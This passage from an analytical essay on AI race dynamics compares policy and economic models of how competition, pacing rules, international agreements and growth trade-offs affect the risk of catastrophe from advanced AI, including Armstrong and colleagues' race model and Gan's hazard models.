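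The model treats the rival as a fixed deadline, although real rivals would respond to a slowdown. It also leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends, because it assumes that AI systems still under human control at that point can help align their successors.

### Pacing only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations, would make pacing conditional. It finds some support for the signatories' claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but is much less certain how much this would speed up capability progress. For example, Anthropic's tests suggest that capability began rising faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

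Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, the government and companies would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move people and compute from that research to safety and resilience work or to serving customers. Capability might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute wants to avoid more extreme progress, such as a jump as large as the one from Claude Mythos every day.

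The rule is attractive because people with different forecasts can agree to it. Someone who expects automation to change little should expect the threshold never to matter. The Institute also wants any policy to impose little burden or be useful even if the risks turn out to be low, to avoid penalising careful companies, and to disrupt the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, write guidelines on risk thresholds, human oversight and the division of resources between capability and safety. It does not claim that today's automation justifies changing that division.

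Where the resources go matters more than the proposal implies. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the freed compute goes to safety research, but by only 12 if it goes to serving customers. Serving customers may have other benefits, including revenue that keeps companies willing to cooperate, but it is a poor substitute for safety research for preventing a loss of control.

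The choice of threshold also affects when pacing begins. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some members would start aggressive pacing now, and all of them favour trying moderate measures immediately, such as a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. One reason is that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or recognise the milestone only after AI has passed more dangerous ones.

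A threshold based on the current hazard would leave very little time to act. In the main scenario, the hazard reaches the ceiling in month 13 of an 18-month takeoff. If the government took three months to confirm this and move the compute, the pause would start in month 16. By then, a pause that kept safety research at its usual share of compute would add more risk than it removed. Less than three weeks later, the same would be true of a pause that moved all capability compute into safety research.

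## How competition and spending decisions set the balance

Under the pacing rules in the last section, a regulator decides how much compute goes to safety. Without such rules, each developer decides for itself, and its choice depends on what its rivals do and how much it would lose if one of them won. These choices partly determine the growth rates that race models usually take as given. Models of competition and economic growth are attempts to explain the choices, and they suggest which incentives would have to change for developers to put more compute into safety.

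### When cutting safety pays

A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, works out when a developer with one rival should move money from safety to capability. Let f be the chance that the developer finishes first, and s the chance that its AI is safe if it does. The rival's AI is safe with probability s₂. An unsafe AI is worth nothing to the developer, its own safe AI is worth a, and a safe AI built by the rival is worth a smaller amount, b. The developer's expected payoff is

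v = f × a × s + (1 − f) × b × s₂.

Moving a little money to capability raises f and lowers s. Differentiating v shows that the move pays only if

(relative fall in s) / (relative rise in f) < 1 − (b × s₂)/(a × s).

The right-hand side is the fraction of its expected value from winning that the developer loses if the rival wins instead.

Suppose the developer has a 40 percent chance of winning and an 80 percent chance that its AI is safe. The rival's AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and the developer values a safe AI from the rival half as much as its own. The right-hand side is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.6)/0.8, or 0.625. If moving 1 percent of the budget from safety to capability raises the chance of winning to 41 percent and lowers the chance of safety to 79 percent, the relative changes are 2.5 percent and 1.25 percent, a ratio of 0.5. Because this is below 0.625, the developer benefits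 from the move. But the world is left worse off, since the chance that the winner's AI is safe falls slightly, from 68 to 67.8 percent. If the developer valued the rival's safe AI at more than two thirds of its own, it would leave the money in safety.

A very careful rival can remove a developer's temptation to put capability spending ahead of safety. In this example, the developer values a safe win by the rival half as much as its own safe win. If the rival's AI is 95 percent likely to be safe and the developer's only 40 percent, the developer expects more from losing (0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475) than from winning (0.40), so it should move money into safety even though this makes it less likely to win.

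In one of the post's examples, even a reckless rival justifies only limited haste. The developer starts with a chance p of winning. Copying the rival's budget would raise this chance to one half, but would also make the developer's AI as unsafe as the rival's. Both changes are linear in the money moved, and the developer doesn't care who builds a safe AI. A commenter corrected an algebraic slip in the post's answer, and the author agreed. In the corrected answer, the developer should hurry only if p is below one quarter, and only until its chance of winning reaches one quarter. This holds however reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival is more important to beat but also more dangerous to copy.

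These results assume that the chance of winning rises smoothly with spending. If the developer that spends more on capability always wins, one that is just behind can turn a certain loss into a certain win by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Its rival can then do the same, and the two drive each other's safety down.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s.

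If a team builds a safe AI, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

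s = μ/(e × n),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. The two-player condition leads to the same formula, since the relative loss from a rival's victory is e when every team is equally careful.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to some examples. It shows the chance of disaster for three levels of information.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
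|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely in this model. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. But adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

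Surprisingly, the race is safest when capabilities are unknown. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how much safety it can choose before the second team has a reason to overtake it. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it can choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, so winning would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5). In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

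This is a weak argument for secrecy. A commenter on the forum post, who writes a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that information is harmful in the model largely because the highest score always wins. Real developers don't know who will win, and a company that comes second can still earn a lot of money. Another commenter thought a better model would have hundreds of rounds, each paying developers in proportion to their capability. Developers would then cut safety to get this year's revenue and investment, whatever they believed about the final prize.

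### Several developers and a shared hazard

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds competition to the hazard model from the last section. Several developers each choose how much compute to put into capability research. One of them wins a commercial prize, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but not certain to. With the fitted numbers, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating it by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys what all of them have.

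Let V be the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if every developer takes one more month. Suppose one of three developers considers taking an extra month alone. It avoids only V/3, because the other two carry on as before. The month reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent through delay and by another 2.5 percent through lower odds of winning the prize. It therefore slows down only if V/3 exceeds 2.75 percent, which means V must exceed about 8.3 percent. If a common rule slows all three equally, nobody's odds change and the industry avoids all of V. The month is then worthwhile if V exceeds 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower.

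| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

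The second row is an input, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that three developers would race at the AI Futures Project's full speed. The model is therefore not evidence that they will, but it shows how strong the competition would have to be to explain such a race. Replacing the contest with a lottery closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each developer first has to count the whole hazard its own research creates, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. The effects of competition and of not counting the whole hazard multiply each other, so no single figure is correct for how much of the danger comes from competition.

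Restraint by one developer reduces the risk less than a common rule does. If one of the three developers cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves.

In the model, better safety research also makes developers race faster. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and developers kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. A required safety share has the same effect on racing. If every developer had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing developers would use the other 75 percent for capability and none for serving customers, and the risk would be 54 percent.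 Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. For this reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed.

If developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, open-source releases come with a delay and leave some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too.

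As in the single-developer model, slowing capability research lowers the risk only if safety research reduces the hazard. The direction of the result depends less on the level of danger. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. The model leaves out revenue from customers and the benefits of AI to everyone else, so 0.06 percent is not a recommendation for society.

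### Agreements that run out of time

A government that slows its own developers risks letting other countries catch up. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, which starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stopped, the second country would need about a year to catch up, as in the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. The leader could therefore pause alone for about a year. A longer pause requires an agreement, and each country must be able to respond if the other secretly breaks it.

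In the example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2. Inspectors make m discoveries a month on average, so they catch a cheat within w months with probability 1 − exp(−mw). A cheat that gets caught ends up in an open race. Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × exp(−mw),

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Inspections cost each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.056. The countries therefore need at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, in which to respond.

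The time a cheating follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause even if both sides obey until then, because their stocks of chips keep growing. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Cooperation is possible until month 18.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the original inspection cost. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has described a plan in which the United States and China pause for five years.

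Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections without data, so these dates are not forecasts. More danger also doesn't necessarily make agreement easier. The example assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in an open race. In the full takeoff model that risk is 80 percent, so a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its threat to do so would not be credible until six months of safety research had made a race less deadly, and cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

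Foreign competition also changes which domestic rule is best. If the follower races, the leader's monthly risk ceiling raises the chance that either country causes a catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling delays the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. A rule that puts 5 percent of compute into capability and 25 percent into safety lowers the chance to 41 percent.

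### When faster growth lowers risk

Economists have asked the same question about technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to studies that assume halting technological development would be perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, the danger continues for as long as people live with them without protection. Growth can then lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and making societies rich enough to pay for safety.

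In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as δ(A), where A is the level of technology. If technology advances at speed v, the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ δ(A)/v dA.

This is the state hazard from the last section, without any safety knowledge that builds up over time, so doubling the speed halves X.

The result can reverse if experiments are themselves dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, draws attention to the case in which the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each additional experiment per year adds more danger than the last. Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and experiments add 0.025 percent times the square of the speed, with today's speed equal to 1. The risk of achieving what now takes a year of progress is then

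0.1/v + 0.025v percent.

Cumulative risk is 0.125 percent at today's speed and falls to its lowest, 0.1 percent, at twice that speed. It is back to 0.125 percent at four times today's speed and reaches 0.21 percent at eight times. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk.

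Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result doesn't carry over directly to AI, because in their model protective technologies arrive sooner when growth speeds up. In Gan's models, going faster is usually more dangerous because safety knowledge depends on calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is a reason to welcome faster AI progress only if that progress also brings forward protections such as alignment methods and vaccines.

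### How much risk to accept and how much to spend

Growth can also be worth some risk for its own sake. The economist Charles Jones took up this trade-off for AI in 2024, and in 2025 the question of how much to spend on reducing the danger. A minimal version needs three numbers. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by g = 10 percent a year but carries a δ = 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Society can stop using the technology at any time and keep what it has gained. If u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

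g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c).

The left side is the value of the extra consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from extinction.

The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion, θ. If θ = 1, utility is u(c) = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If θ = 2, utility is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility never exceeds 7.

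| Risk aversion | Growth with AI | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% a year | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1 | 20% a year | 70 years | 1.2 million times | 50% |
| 2 | 10% a year | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 2 | 20% a year | 5.5 years | 3 times | 5% |

Doubling the growth rate greatly increases the acceptable risk in the first case and barely changes it in the second. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which people discount the future and the danger rises with consumption. When θ is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. When θ is 1 or less, it should tolerate far more, and the acceptable risk depends strongly on growth.

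The cautious result can reverse if AI lengthens lives. If AI would double everyone's remaining years without making anyone richer, and people valued all those years equally, they should accept a one-time risk of up to 50 percent, whatever θ is, because diminishing returns to consumption don't apply to additional years of life. Such large risks are acceptable in Bostrom's model because the main benefit there is survival. People who agree on how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about how much risk to accept because some expect it to bring mostly wealth and others mostly health.

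The same formulas show why richer societies might buy more safety. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 times annual consumption to 13 times when θ = 2, but only to 6.7 times when θ = 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second reason for welcoming growth depends on this effect and on a decision-maker who cares about long-term survival.

If people would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they value a life at $10 million, and removing a 1 percent risk of extinction is worth $100,000 per person. A safety programme costing $100 per American, or about $34 billion, would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.001 percentage points. This conclusion depends on the assumption that spending reduces the risk. If the remaining problems must be solved one after another, as Soares believes, the next $34 billion might achieve very little, even though a solution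 would be worth trillions.

A company has much less reason to spend on safety than the public does. A company worth $1 trillion would lose $10 billion on average from a 1 percent chance of being destroyed. Americans as a whole would pay up to $34 trillion to avoid the same risk, 3,400 times as much. A developer that considers only its own value could therefore set its safety budget correctly by that measure and still spend far too little for everyone else.

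### Racing and the cautious leader

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. In their view, racing leaves less safety knowledge at each capability level because researchers have less time there. It also makes some of that knowledge useless, since much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Methods for controlling untrustworthy systems also work only up to some level of capability. Laws and treaties take time too, and faster AI development does little to speed them up.

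The argument about time holds if safety progress depends at least partly on calendar time. At Gan's fitted rate, an 18-month takeoff produces 1.55 units of safety knowledge and a 30-month takeoff produces 2.58, so the final system's hazard is about a third as large after the longer takeoff. If extra AI labour speeds up safety and capability equally, racing doesn't change the amount of safety progress made by each level of capability. The point about stopping holds in both cases.

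Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a table of payoffs. Before they count the extra benefits of cooperation, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They correctly note that racing is no longer the best choice whatever the rival does, since racing and restraint give the same payoff if the rival holds back. But with these numbers racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Their argument therefore depends on two further claims.

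One argument for restraint is that cooperation has benefits of its own. If mutual restraint is worth 4 instead of 3, restraint is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below one half. The other argument is that racing provokes the rival. If racing makes the rival certain to race as well, a country that races gets 1. A country that holds back has an expected payoff of 3 multiplied by the chance that the rival also holds back, so restraint is better if that chance is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is fairly high, since they see little evidence that China was racing when they wrote. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, but suggest that a mutual race could be worse than letting the rival win, in which case restraint would still be right.

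Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the case in which reckless developers will build dangerous AI regardless. People who favour a cautious leader argue that a careful developer should then stay ahead and use its lead to make its own system safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety rises with its lead when information is public, which gives this argument some support. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft with two race models, finds that a leader with a large enough advantage can choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win.

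However, a careful developer that tries to take the lead may raise the total risk. Suppose a reckless developer would launch at a 40 percent risk without competition, but competing with a careful developer makes it hurry and raises its risk to 50 percent. If the careful developer can launch at a 20 percent risk, its participation lowers the total risk only if its chance of winning is above one third. If the race forces it to launch at 35 percent, its chance must be above two thirds. A developer that joins the race for safety's sake should be able to estimate these numbers and say whether it would slow down once ahead.

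A careful developer can also lose its lead if another country steals its model. That country catches up at once, and the developer loses the months it had meant to spend on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security, on which level 5 would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.

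*Agreements Have a Clock* tests the case more directly by having the leader pause for 12 months and move its capability compute into safety while the follower races. If the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it has finished too, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent, because the leader has made its own AI much safer but is still exposed to the follower's. That chance falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. So a cautious leader needs either safety methods that its rival will use or a way to make the rival's AI harmless after winning the race.
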